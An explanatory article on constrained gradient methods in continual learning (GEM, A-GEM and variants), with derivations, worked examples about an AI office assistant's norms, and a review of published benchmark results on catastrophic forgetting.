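# Constrained gradient updates in continual learning, and keeping earlier norms while learning new ones

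## Learning norms one after another, and how earlier ones are lost

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a single model can learn a sequence of tasks when little of the data from earlier tasks is still available. Neural networks trained on something new tend to lose what they learned before, often quickly and drastically. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), averaged GEM (A-GEM) and orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) are designed to prevent this by altering each training step so that it does little or no damage to performance on earlier tasks. The main alternative, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data.

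GEM and A-GEM were developed on image-recognition problems. A task can also be a norm, a social rule about how to behave. The problem is then how a system can learn a new norm without starting to violate the ones it already follows.

Developers cannot collect every norm in advance and train once. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, training a model to behave as people want usually assumes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences. Any later change means repeating the whole procedure, which becomes impractical when new regulations, shifting cultural norms or newly found failures call for targeted corrections. *Reading the Room* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed target cannot follow norms that a community adopts, enforces and changes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also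 simulated a population in which each person has an AI assistant that pulls them towards a stored picture of their past values. When circumstances shifted, a strong, unvarying pull kept people attached to values that no longer suited them. The simulation assumes this pull rather than measuring it, so it shows only what could happen.

### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. One of the small image classifiers in the original GEM experiments had 1,109,240 of them. The symbol θ stands for the whole list of parameters.

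The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over every case the network might meet. Nobody knows how those cases are distributed, so training instead minimises the average loss over the available examples, in the hope that they are typical (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022, *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*).

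The gradient, g, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Taken together they form an arrow in parameter space that points in the direction of steepest rise, and training moves the other way:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Training consists of thousands of such steps, each with a new gradient.

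### Turning a norm into a loss

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it. This demand separates norms from habits. Many people take milk in their coffee, but they don't insist that others do, as they insist on queueing.

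A network needs example cases to learn an instruction of this kind, because it cannot train on the instruction directly. For example, an AI office assistant may have learned to keep confidences (norm A) and to credit other people's work (norm B), and its operator now wants it to answer managers' questions fully (norm C). For norm A, the operator might write a few hundred situations. In one, an employee has told the assistant that she is looking for another job, and a colleague asks it about her plans. In the right reply, the assistant declines to tell him, and in the wrong one, it passes the news on. The loss on that example is low if the network gives the right reply a high probability and the wrong one a low probability. The loss on norm A, written L_A, is the average loss over all the situations.

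The wrong replies matter here because, as Malle and colleagues point out, there is usually nothing to see when people comply with a prohibition, so a record of good conduct contains very little about what it rules out. Norms also depend on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene. Examples drawn from one part of office life may therefore leave most of the situations a norm covers untested.

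Low loss on the examples is only a proxy for compliance. In 2019, Malle and colleagues defined compliance as following a norm because one knows that the community follows and demands it. They objected that systems which learn from observed behaviour or rewards merely match the pattern, without representing the norm. They also claimed that such systems cannot express what they have learned, which is less convincing now that language models can recite rules fluently. But the loss still does not measure the reasons behind a reply. Even if only outward conduct matters, a training method's guarantee about L_A does not extend to situations the examples leave out.

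### Catastrophic forgetting

Once training on norm C begins, each step lowers L_C, which includes neither L_A nor L_B. A parameter change that lowers L_C therefore counts as progress however much it raises L_A and L_B. Sodhani and colleagues give this explanation for catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and found drastic forgetting of the first set after only a little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget so much less in comparable conditions. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected only mild forgetting, because they reasonably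 guessed that many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

The networks were large enough to hold both tasks, since the same network learns both well when their examples are interleaved, as van de Ven and colleagues stress. Some set of parameters therefore works for both tasks, but sequential training either doesn't find it or doesn't stay there. A network that keeps everything it has learned, on the other hand, may be unable to learn anything new. This tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. A low forgetting score alone doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that never updated the network would get a perfect score.

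Measuring any of this takes more than one number. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the network on every task after each stage of training and write R_{i,j} for its accuracy on task j once it has finished learning task i. With T tasks in all, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R_{T,i}, for i from 1 to T

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it:

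BWT = (1/(T−1)) × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), for i from 1 to T−1

Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later learning improved performance on earlier tasks. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, also report worst-case forgetting, which is the largest drop on any earlier task from its best accuracy at any previous stage to its final accuracy.

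Some invented figures for the office assistant show why the worst case deserves a number of its own.

| Accuracy on test cases | Norm A | Norm B | Norm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After learning B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| After learning C | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Average accuracy at the end is about 0.82. Backward transfer is −0.16, the mean of a 0.35 drop on A and a 0.03 gain on B. Worst-case forgetting is 0.35. An operator who looked only at the average would think the assistant was fairly competent, even though it gets four in ten cases involving employees' secrets wrong.

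Real results from plain sequential training can be worse than that. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each version, average accuracy ended at 0.53 and backward transfer at −0.08. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. The same network reached 0.89 after five passes over the same data in shuffled order. These figures imply that accuracy on each version just after learning it averaged about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so the network learned each version better with five passes but then lost roughly half of that accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar gap on a version of the digit task that scrambles the pixels differently each time, with 47.9% accuracy for plain sequential training and 95.3% for training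 on everything shuffled together.

Scrambled digits are a harsh test because the inputs of one task have nothing in common with those of the next, whereas norms of office conduct share a language and a good deal of common sense. The size of these drops probably does not carry over to such norms, but forgetting itself does. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, in all six possible orders. Although the training data was harmless, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier results of this sort as suggesting that such erosion is a structural property of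 fine-tuning and does not require malicious data. That fits the mechanism, since the training objective did not include refusing harmful requests and so did nothing to preserve that behaviour.

By contrast, an idealised learner that kept a running tally of evidence would need about as many contrary observations to undo a disposition as it took to form it, according to a calculation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). To test whether language models come close to this, the paper proposes teaching one a rule of conduct and then rewarding it only for completing tasks.

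### The first-order rule

Forgetting happens one step at a time, so it helps to know what a single step does to an earlier norm. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on earlier norm k, and let g̃ be the direction that training actually uses, which in plain training is just g. The step moves the first parameter by −η times the first entry of g̃. The loss on norm k changes by roughly that distance multiplied by its slope, the first entry of g_k. Doing the same for every parameter and adding up gives

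L_k(θ − ηg̃) − L_k(θ) ≈ −η⟨g_k, g̃⟩

where ⟨g_k, g̃⟩ is the inner product: multiply matching entries and sum. The inner product also equals the length of g_k times the length of g̃ times the cosine of the angle between them, and so its sign depends on the angle alone. An acute angle means that the step lowers the loss on norm k as well. At a right angle the loss stays put, to first order. An obtuse angle means harm.

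GEM, A-GEM and OGD all rely on this approximation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that using it as a test requires the loss to be close to linear over the length of the step and the stored examples to represent the earlier task. If both conditions hold, one can compute g_k from the stored examples, check the angle, and correct the step if the angle is obtuse, without keeping a copy of the old network for comparison.

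The approximation drops terms in η², which depend on how the loss curves. These terms are usually tiny for a single small step. But if training on norm k stopped exactly at the bottom of its loss, g_k is zero, so the rule predicts no change for any step and only the dropped terms remain.

As a worked example, suppose the office assistant's network has only three parameters. When training on norm C starts, the gradients are g_A = (1, 0, 0) for keeping confidences, g_B = (0, 1, 0) for crediting others, and g = (−2, 3, 1) for answering managers fully. A plain gradient step uses g unchanged.

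| Norm | Gradient | Inner product with g | Change in loss after a plain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, keep confidences | (1, 0, 0) | −2 | +2η |
| B, credit others' work | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | −3η |
| C, answer managers fully | (−2, 3, 1) | 14 | −14η |

With η = 0.01, the loss on C falls by 0.14 and the loss on B by 0.03, while the loss on A rises by 0.02. The angle between g and g_A is about 122 degrees, and between g and g_B about 37. The loss on A rises entirely because of the first parameter, since increasing it lowers the loss on C but raises the loss on A. The change in the second parameter lowers the loss on both B and C, and the third parameter affects only C.

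### Four readings of "must not violate the old norms"

Whether that plain step is acceptable depends on what the operator meant by asking that the new norm not violate the old ones.

She may have meant that the assistant should respond exactly as before in every situation that norms A and B already cover. This is the aim of OGD, and the case for it is strongest where someone has checked the old behaviour, since any new response, even one with a lower loss, is unchecked. The plain step fails to meet this aim because it changes the responses for both A and B. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this reading for GEM because holding old predictions fixed makes positive backward transfer impossible. If learning to answer managers fully also teaches the assistant to name who did the work, a strict ban on change would prevent that improvement.

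Or she may have meant that no earlier norm should get worse, though any of them may get better. Then ⟨g_k, g̃⟩ must be zero or more for each earlier norm k separately, which is GEM's condition. The plain step fails because it makes A worse, even though it improves B. People tend to think about confidences this way too. They don't think careful footnotes in someone else's report make up for leaking an employee's job search. Worst-case forgetting is the natural score for this reading.

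A-GEM requires only that the average loss over the earlier norms not increase. The plain step meets this condition because it lowers the combined loss on A and B by η, and so lowers their average by η/2. A-GEM therefore allows the assistant to become a little less discreet. This looks like a bad trade-off with two norms, but it is easier to defend with fifty, where a step that helps forty-nine considerably and hurts one very slightly seems worth taking. Chaudhry and colleagues make this argument, observing that separate constraints can block a step that would have lowered the average loss.

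Finally, the operator may care only that the network ends up good at A, B and C, and not about individual steps. The obvious method is then to train on the old and new examples together. Replay does this with a stored sample of the old examples. Companies often use all the data, and van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners tend to retrain the entire network from scratch every so often, despite the expense. A rise of 2η in the loss on A is acceptable to this operator if later steps reverse it, and joint training has no constraint against it. If A and C conflict permanently, the balance between them depends on how many examples of each the operator included and how heavily she weighted them.

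## Gradient episodic memory gives each earlier norm its own constraint

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed GEM for a network that trains on each example once, in small batches, and can store only a few examples. The stored examples form the episodic memory, which is divided by task. For the office assistant, one part would hold situations about keeping confidences and another, situations about crediting people's work.

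The obvious way to use such a memory is to train on it together with the new data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato dismissed this in a sentence because they expected the network to overfit, memorizing the few stored examples without improving on other cases of the same task. None of the methods they compared with GEM simply trained on the stored examples, so this expectation was not tested until later comparisons with replay. The other existing option, holding the old predictions fixed, would have ruled out positive backward transfer.

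Their own proposal was to keep the stored examples out of the training objective and use them to set limits. While the assistant learns norm C, training solves

minimise L_C(θ) subject to L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_start) for every earlier norm k

Here L_k is the average loss over the stored examples of norm k, and θ_start is the parameters when training on C began. The loss on an earlier norm may fall but may not end higher than it started. Nothing in the optimisation problem pushes L_k below this limit, so the network is under less pressure to memorise the stored examples.

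GEM resets the limit each time training on a new norm begins. If the assistant became slightly less discreet while learning norm B, the limit on L_A during training on norm C is the slightly higher loss it had after norm B. GEM therefore guards against further decline but does not require the network to recover what it has already lost.

### From a limit on the loss to a test on the angle

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato then made the problem easier to solve with two changes. They first replaced the limit on the final loss with a condition on every step, because if no single step raises L_k, L_k can't end above its starting value. This removes the need to keep a copy of the old network, although McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) point out in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* that storing the old loss values would be enough to remove that need.

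The step-by-step condition is stricter than the original one. Suppose L_A starts at 0.30 and drops to 0.25 early in training on C. Under the original condition, L_A could rise back to 0.30 if that helped the model learn C, but under the step-by-step condition it has to stay at or below 0.25. Any improvement on an earlier norm must therefore be kept for the rest of training.

The second move was to apply the first-order rule, under which a step raises the loss on norm k only if it makes an obtuse angle with g_k. At each step GEM computes the new gradient g and one gradient g_k from each store, and checks whether

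⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier norm k

If every inner product passes, GEM takes the plain step. If any of them fails, GEM replaces g with the closest direction that satisfies all the constraints:

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier norm k

The bars denote vector length. Each constraint divides parameter space along a flat boundary perpendicular to g_k and allows only one side. The allowed sides overlap in a wedge. When g lies outside the wedge, g̃ is the nearest point on its surface, so the update stays as close as possible to the one that training on the data for norm C alone would give.

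Because g̃ is the nearest point to g in a wedge of this kind, ⟨g, g̃⟩ equals ‖g̃‖². To first order, the projected step therefore changes the loss on the new norm by −η‖g̃‖², which can't be positive. The correction can slow the learning of norm C, or stop it if g̃ is zero, but it doesn't reverse it.

### One variable for each earlier norm

Finding g̃ means solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. This program has one unknown for each network parameter, or more than a million at every training step even for a small image classifier. The equivalent dual problem has only one unknown for each earlier norm.

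To derive it, attach a multiplier v_k ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the expression

½‖g̃ − g‖² − Σ v_k⟨g̃, g_k⟩

Setting its derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives

g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k = g + Gᵀv

where G is the matrix whose rows are the gradients g_k. The corrected update is thus the new gradient plus some amount of each old gradient. Substituting this back leaves a problem in v alone:

minimise ½vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0

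The entries of GGᵀ are the inner products between the old gradients, and those of Gg are their inner products with the new one. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is half the squared length of g + Gᵀv. The solution is therefore the shortest vector reachable by adding non-negative amounts of the old gradients to g. If the corrected step lowers the loss on norm k, then v_k is zero. A positive v_k means that the correction had to hold the loss on norm k constant.

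Lopez-Paz and Ranzato print G with a minus sign in front of the gradients. Taken literally, the minus sign reverses the constraint and permits only steps that leave the earlier norms unchanged or make them worse. McAlister and colleagues restate the problem with the correct plus sign.

In the office example, g_A = (1, 0, 0), g_B = (0, 1, 0) and g = (−2, 3, 1). The old gradients are at right angles and have length 1, so GGᵀ is the identity matrix and the dual becomes

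minimise ½(v_A² + v_B²) − 2v_A + 3v_B subject to v_A, v_B ≥ 0

The first variable is best at 2. The second would be best at −3, which the constraint forbids, so it stays at 0. With v = (2, 0), the projected gradient is

g̃ = (−2, 3, 1) + 2 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 3, 1)

| Step | Direction | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B | Change in loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−2, 3, 1) | +2η | −3η | −14η |
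| GEM | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | −3η | −10η |

GEM cancels the change in the first parameter, the only change that made the assistant less discreet. The assistant now learns a little more slowly how to answer managers, but it still improves just as much at crediting others.

The answer was easy to find because the two old gradients are orthogonal. If g_B had been (−2, −1, 0), the plain step would have lowered the loss on B by η, but correcting for A alone, which gives (0, 3, 1), would have raised it by 3η. Solving for both norms together gives v = (8, 3) and g̃ = (0, 0, 1). This step leaves the losses on A and B unchanged and lowers the loss on C by only η. GEM has to solve for all the earlier norms at once because correcting one conflict can create another.

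Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, tried a shortcut that ignores such overlaps and computes each v_k separately. It relies on the fact that random directions in a very high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. On three image benchmarks, the shortcut did about as well as solving the full problem. But gradients for related norms are hardly random, and in the modified example the shortcut would return (0, 3, 1), which harms B.

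### Memory strength

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a small constant γ to every entry of v after solving the dual. They reported that this favoured improvements on earlier tasks, and said little more about it. They chose 0.5 for all three of their datasets from a range of values between 0 and 1. AImageLab's *GEM*, a public implementation of the method, still uses 0.5 by default.

In the example, adding 0.5 to both entries of v gives v = (2.5, 0.5) and g̃ = (0.5, 3.5, 1). The loss on A now falls by 0.5η and the loss on B by 3.5η. The unmodified projection left the loss on A unchanged. But adding half of g_A to the update is the same as training on the stored examples of norm A at half weight, so the constant brings back some of the direct training on memory that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had argued against.

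Liu and colleagues call this constant the memory strength and found that it raised final average accuracy by 1.85 percentage points on scrambled digits and 1.55 on rotated ones. They explain the gain by the small size of the memory. GEM's constraint applies only to the stored examples, so a step that is harmless on 256 stored images may still reduce performance on the rest of the task. They derive a worst-case bound on this gap between the stored examples and the full task, and part of the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of stored examples. Requiring ⟨g_k, g̃⟩ to be somewhat above zero leaves a margin for the gap but slows progress on the new task.

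This explanation fits Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's description of the constant better than it fits the version Liu and colleagues analyse, in which every v_k must be at least q. With q = 0.5, the office example has v = (2, 0.5) and g̃ = (0, 3.5, 1). All the additional protection goes to B, which was in no danger, while A stays at the boundary because its multiplier was already above q. Any norm in sharp conflict with the new one likewise gets no safety margin on that step. Over thousands of steps, though, most norms will probably have some steps where the conflict is mild, and the margin they get on those steps may be enough to explain the gains.

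### The 2017 experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on three sequences of twenty tasks. One used scrambled digits, one used rotated digits, and one used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with five classes per task. Each digit task had 1,000 training examples, and each photograph task had 2,500. The digit network had two hidden layers of 100 units. In the main runs, the network trained on each example once, in batches of ten, so each digit task took only about a hundred steps. GEM stored the last 256 examples of every task.

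One of the rivals was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss for moving parameters that were important to earlier tasks. These are the results on rotated digits:

| Method | Accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer, one pass | Accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
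| GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | n/a | 0.89 | n/a |

GEM did as well as training on all the tasks at once, a remarkable result in 2017 for a method that learned the tasks in sequence. But its memory was large, holding 5,120 of the 20,000 training examples, about a quarter.

The large gap between GEM and plain training after one pass also comes mostly from how well they learned each version at first, rather than from forgetting. The detailed accuracies imply that GEM's network averaged about 0.86 on each version just after learning it, against about 0.6 for plain training, which accounts for more than two thirds of the difference in final accuracy. The likely reason is that the best learning rate was 0.1 for GEM but only 0.003 for plain training, presumably because larger steps would have made plain training forget more. The five-pass results are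 better evidence of retention, because plain training forgot heavily there, while GEM lost only 0.02.

The +0.05 figure for backward transfer is probably a misprint. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's appendix gives 0.0048 for the same experiment, and the accuracies printed there agree with the smaller number. Liu and colleagues got 0.0057 when they ran GEM on rotated digits themselves. On this evidence, GEM preserved average performance on earlier tasks but barely improved it.

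The average also obscures large changes in accuracy on individual versions. Ten of the nineteen earlier versions ended with lower accuracy than when the network first learned them, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the first version started at 0.72, rose to 0.84 after the second, fell to 0.68 after the fifteenth and finished at 0.73. This counts as a small gain in backward transfer, although accuracy finished 11 points below its peak. GEM had a constraint for that version at every step, so either the stored examples were not representative enough or the first-order approximation allowed small losses. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

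Memory size made a large difference on the photographs:

| Stored examples in total | 200 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM's average accuracy | 0.487 | 0.579 | 0.633 | 0.654 |

Plain sequential training reached 0.463, so GEM with 200 stored examples, ten for each task, was hardly better than no protection. A constraint computed from ten photographs of five kinds of object evidently does little to preserve accuracy on the task's other photographs.

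Networks trained with GEM forgot more in later tests under harder conditions. Liu and colleagues trained on each scrambled-digit task for 500 batches, about five times as long as in 2017, and measured a backward transfer of −4.6 percentage points for GEM, where Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had reported a gain of 2.5. Plain training lost 30 points in the same test, so GEM still prevented most of the forgetting. It prevented much less when the images changed style, for example from photographs to sketches. Across 90 short sequences of this kind, backward transfer averaged −7.4 points with GEM and −10.9 without it. McAlister and colleagues applied GEM to dense associative memories, networks that store patterns and recall them from partial cues, and found that it made learning unstable and in some configurations ruined it.

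### What a separate constraint offers a norm

All this evidence comes from image and pattern recognition, but GEM's separate treatment of each task is clearly appealing when the tasks are norms. Suppose the office assistant also has a norm about what to do when an employee reports harassment. This may come up three times a year, while questions of credit come up every day. Under GEM the harassment norm has its own store of examples, its own gradient and its own constraint, so gains on crediting others can't offset losses on it. The test depends on the angle between g and g_k, so a norm doesn't get more weight because it has more stored examples or comes up more often in daily use.

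That equality depends on the examples stored for each norm. The results with 200 stored photographs suggest that a constraint based on ten written cases would give a norm almost no protection. An operator who wants to protect a rare norm should therefore write many more cases for it than its share of the assistant's work would justify. A few hundred short situations take up almost no storage, so she can keep them all, which leaves uncovered only the situations she didn't anticipate. Computation is a bigger problem than storage, because GEM needs a separate gradient for every earlier norm at each step.

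She also has to decide what counts as one norm. L_A is an average over all the stored situations about confidences, so the constraint allows a step that makes the assistant less careful with medical information as long as it becomes more careful about job searches. Liu and colleagues addressed a similar problem by dividing each task's memory in two and giving each half its own constraint. On the photographs, average backward transfer improved from −1.4 to −0.4 points. Dividing the memory in three worked less well, which they attributed to leaving too few directions open for learning. The operator could give medical information its own store, but she can't do this for every kind of secret without making new norms harder to learn.

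GEM also allows earlier norms to improve, which McAlister and colleagues count among its main advantages over penalties such as EWC's. These penalties apply whichever way important parameters move, so they discourage good changes along with bad ones. GEM allows a large change in how the assistant treats norm B if the loss on the stored cases goes down.

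## Averaged gradient episodic memory constrains only the average

GEM needs more computation with every norm it protects, because each one adds a gradient to compute at every training step. Chaudhry and colleagues, who presented A-GEM at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, thought this made GEM impractical for long sequences of tasks. At each step, GEM goes through the whole episodic memory and stores all the gradients at once. For a language model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes and fifty take up 800 gigabytes.

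Once enough tasks have accumulated, GEM also has to correct almost every step. Chaudhry and colleagues found this by counting constraint violations on scrambled digits, with 5,500 steps per task, and on the CIFAR-100 photographs, with 250 per task. This is probably because each earlier task adds a constraint that a step can violate. If each earlier gradient had an even chance of making an obtuse angle with the new one, independently of the others, a step would satisfy every constraint half the time with one earlier task, but only once in 65,536 steps with sixteen.

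### A single constraint

A-GEM pools the stored examples of all the earlier norms. While the assistant learns norm C, training solves

minimise L_C(θ) subject to L_M(θ) ≤ L_M(θ_start)

where L_M is the average loss over the entire memory. As in GEM, this limit becomes a test on the angle at each step, but now there is only one old gradient to test against. A-GEM draws a random batch from the memory, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, g_ref, and looks for the closest direction to g that does not raise this loss:

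minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0

If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is zero or more, g already satisfies the constraint and A-GEM takes the plain step. If it is negative, the nearest allowed direction lies on the boundary, where ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ = 0. To find it, attach a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the constraint and set the derivative of ½‖g̃ − g‖² − α⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ with respect to g̃ to zero. This gives

g̃ = g + αg_ref

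Substituting this into the boundary condition gives gᵀg_ref + αg_refᵀg_ref = 0, so α = −gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref and

g̃ = g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref) g_ref

The correction removes only the part of g that lies along g_ref. It takes two inner products, however many earlier norms there are. The formula applies only when the angle between g and g_ref is obtuse. At an acute angle, α would be negative, and the correction would remove the part of the step that was improving the earlier norms.

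### What the average lets through

Suppose the office assistant's memory holds equal numbers of examples of norms A and B. The average of g_A = (1, 0, 0) and g_B = (0, 1, 0) is g_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The inner product of g_ref and g = (−2, 3, 1) is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. This passes the test, so A-GEM takes the plain step.

| Step | Direction | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B | Change in loss on C |
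|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−2, 3, 1) | +2η | −3η | −14η |
| GEM | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | −3η | −10η |
| A-GEM | (−2, 3, 1) | +2η | −3η | −14η |

The model gets worse at keeping confidences, but it improves more at crediting others, so the average doesn't show the harm. Because A-GEM constrains only this average, training can weaken one norm if it strengthens another enough. The operator would not notice if she monitored only the average.

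Even when A-GEM corrects the step, the loss on A can still rise while the loss on B falls. If the new gradient were (−2, 1, 1), its inner product with g_ref would be −0.5, and the correction would give (−1.5, 1.5, 1). The average loss on the old norms would stay constant because a rise of 1.5η on A would cancel a fall of 1.5η on B. GEM would have used (0, 1, 1), which leaves the loss on A unchanged but lowers the loss on C by 2η instead of 5.5η. A-GEM learns the new norm faster here because its constraint allows the loss on A to rise.

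Having many norms doesn't guarantee that the loss on any one of them will rise only slightly. With fifty equally represented norms, the loss on one can rise by 49 times the average fall in loss on the others. The assistant could become much worse at handling reports of harassment while improving too little on the other norms for anyone to notice.

Under A-GEM, unlike under GEM, a norm's weight also depends on how many of the stored examples belong to it. If 20 of 1,000 stored cases concern harassment, a random batch of 128 contains two or three of them on average, and about one batch in sixteen contains none. On those steps, nothing directly protects the harassment norm. The operator can store more harassment cases or draw them more often, which makes it harder for updates to sacrifice the norm for others but does not rule it out.

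This problem is partly self-limiting. With the loss functions normally used to train classifiers and language models, examples that the network answers correctly and confidently add almost nothing to the gradient, while those it gets wrong add a lot. As the assistant grows less discreet, the cases about keeping confidences will therefore tend to make up more of g_ref until A-GEM starts correcting the steps that harm them, but by then the assistant will already have become less discreet.

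### How A-GEM compared with GEM

Researchers had usually chosen settings such as the learning rate by running through the whole sequence of tasks many times, which makes little sense for a method meant to train on each example once. Chaudhry and colleagues tuned these settings on the first three of twenty tasks, using as many passes as they needed. They then trained a new network on the other seventeen in a single pass and scored it only on those. GEM and A-GEM both stored 250 examples for each digit task and 65 for each photograph task. In this table, forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy.

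| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: forgetting | Digits: training time | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: forgetting | Photographs: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 47.9% | 0.51 | 186 s | 42.9% | 0.25 | 105 s |
| EWC | 68.3% | 0.29 | 403 s | 42.4% | 0.26 | 250 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 0.06 | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 0.06 | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 0.06 | 477 s | 62.3% | 0.07 | 449 s |
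| All tasks shuffled together | 95.3% | n/a | n/a | 68.3% | n/a | n/a |

A-GEM matched GEM's accuracy, and Chaudhry and colleagues report that it was about 100 times faster and used a tenth of the memory. The memory figure follows from storing two gradients instead of twenty. The speed figure is hard to reconcile with their training times, which make A-GEM about 7 times faster on digits and 12 times faster on photographs. That is still a large speedup, and it should grow with the number of tasks.

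In the photograph experiment, the batch for g_ref was 1,300 examples, enough to hold the entire memory of twenty tasks, so the result doesn't show the effect of sampling. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, later ran A-GEM with batches of 256 and got 61.3%, so a smaller sample seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a method that kept the constraints separate and needed little computation. At each step, it picked one earlier task at random and enforced only that task's constraint. Its accuracy was 88.2% on digits and 56.2% on photographs, below A-GEM on both. In the office example, this method would protect A on about half the steps and let A's loss rise by 2η on the others.

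Their appendix compares GEM and A-GEM on worst-case forgetting, where GEM should do better. On stored photographs, the worst-affected task dropped by 0.05 with GEM and 0.15 with A-GEM. On stored digits, the drops were 0 and 0.008. On new photographs, however, they were nearly equal, at 0.14 and 0.15. GEM protected each task's 65 stored photographs, but that protection mostly did not carry over to other photographs from the same task.

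They expected A-GEM to have higher average accuracy in return, but the results show little sign of this. GEM had the higher average on digits, both stored (99.5% against 99.3%) and new. A-GEM's lead of about one point on new photographs is no larger than the variation between runs. The main advantage of A-GEM is that it takes little computation.

The similar worst-case scores on new photographs are only weak evidence that a pooled constraint would protect each norm. Chaudhry and colleagues divided the photographs into tasks at random, so there is no reason to expect the same task to be harmed at every step. Norms can conflict systematically, as when answering managers fully repeatedly conflicts with keeping confidences. A pooled constraint would then tend to weaken the same norm each time.

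A-GEM has also sometimes done worse than GEM in other tests. In the notes in *gem_agem_mnist.py*, a public script that runs both methods, GEM scored 92.6% and A-GEM 83.5% on five scrambled-digit tasks, though GEM had a larger network and twice as many stored examples. When each task contained different digits, GEM reached 93.3%, while A-GEM still forgot badly with up to 1,024 examples per task.

### Variants that change the balance

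Whenever A-GEM corrects a step, it holds the loss on the memory batch constant. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, wanted the step to lower that loss. They scale both gradients to length 1, written ĝ and ĝ_ref, and require

⟨g̃, ĝ_ref⟩ ≥ ε, with ε between 0 and 1

The corrected direction is then

g̃ = ĝ − (⟨ĝ, ĝ_ref⟩ − ε) ĝ_ref

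The method is called ε-soft-GEM, although its constraint is stricter than A-GEM's for any ε above zero. It relaxes the requirement that each update stay as close as possible to the new task's gradient. A larger ε gives the old tasks more influence over each step.

The ε-soft-GEM algorithm doesn't fully enforce this constraint. It corrects a step only when the inner product is negative, so a step that barely helps the old tasks goes through unchanged. The office assistant's step is one of these, so ε-soft-GEM wouldn't change it at any value of ε. Enforcing the constraint at ε = 0.5 would reduce the harm to A by about two fifths but not remove it, because g_ref still pools A with B.

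Hu and colleagues nevertheless measured clear gains over A-GEM. Average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.3% on scrambled digits and from 58.6% to 63.9% on photographs. On a sequence of bird-recognition tasks, it rose from 61.1% to 75.6%, and final accuracy on the first of those tasks rose from 56.6% to 73.3%. Part of the improvement may come from step size, because the algorithm rescales only the steps it corrects.

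The best ε was about 0.07 for digits and 0.5 for photographs, so there is no single good value to carry over to a new problem. Guo and colleagues proposed setting the balance from the losses themselves. They write every update as a weighted sum of the two gradients:

g̃ = α₁g + α₂g_ref

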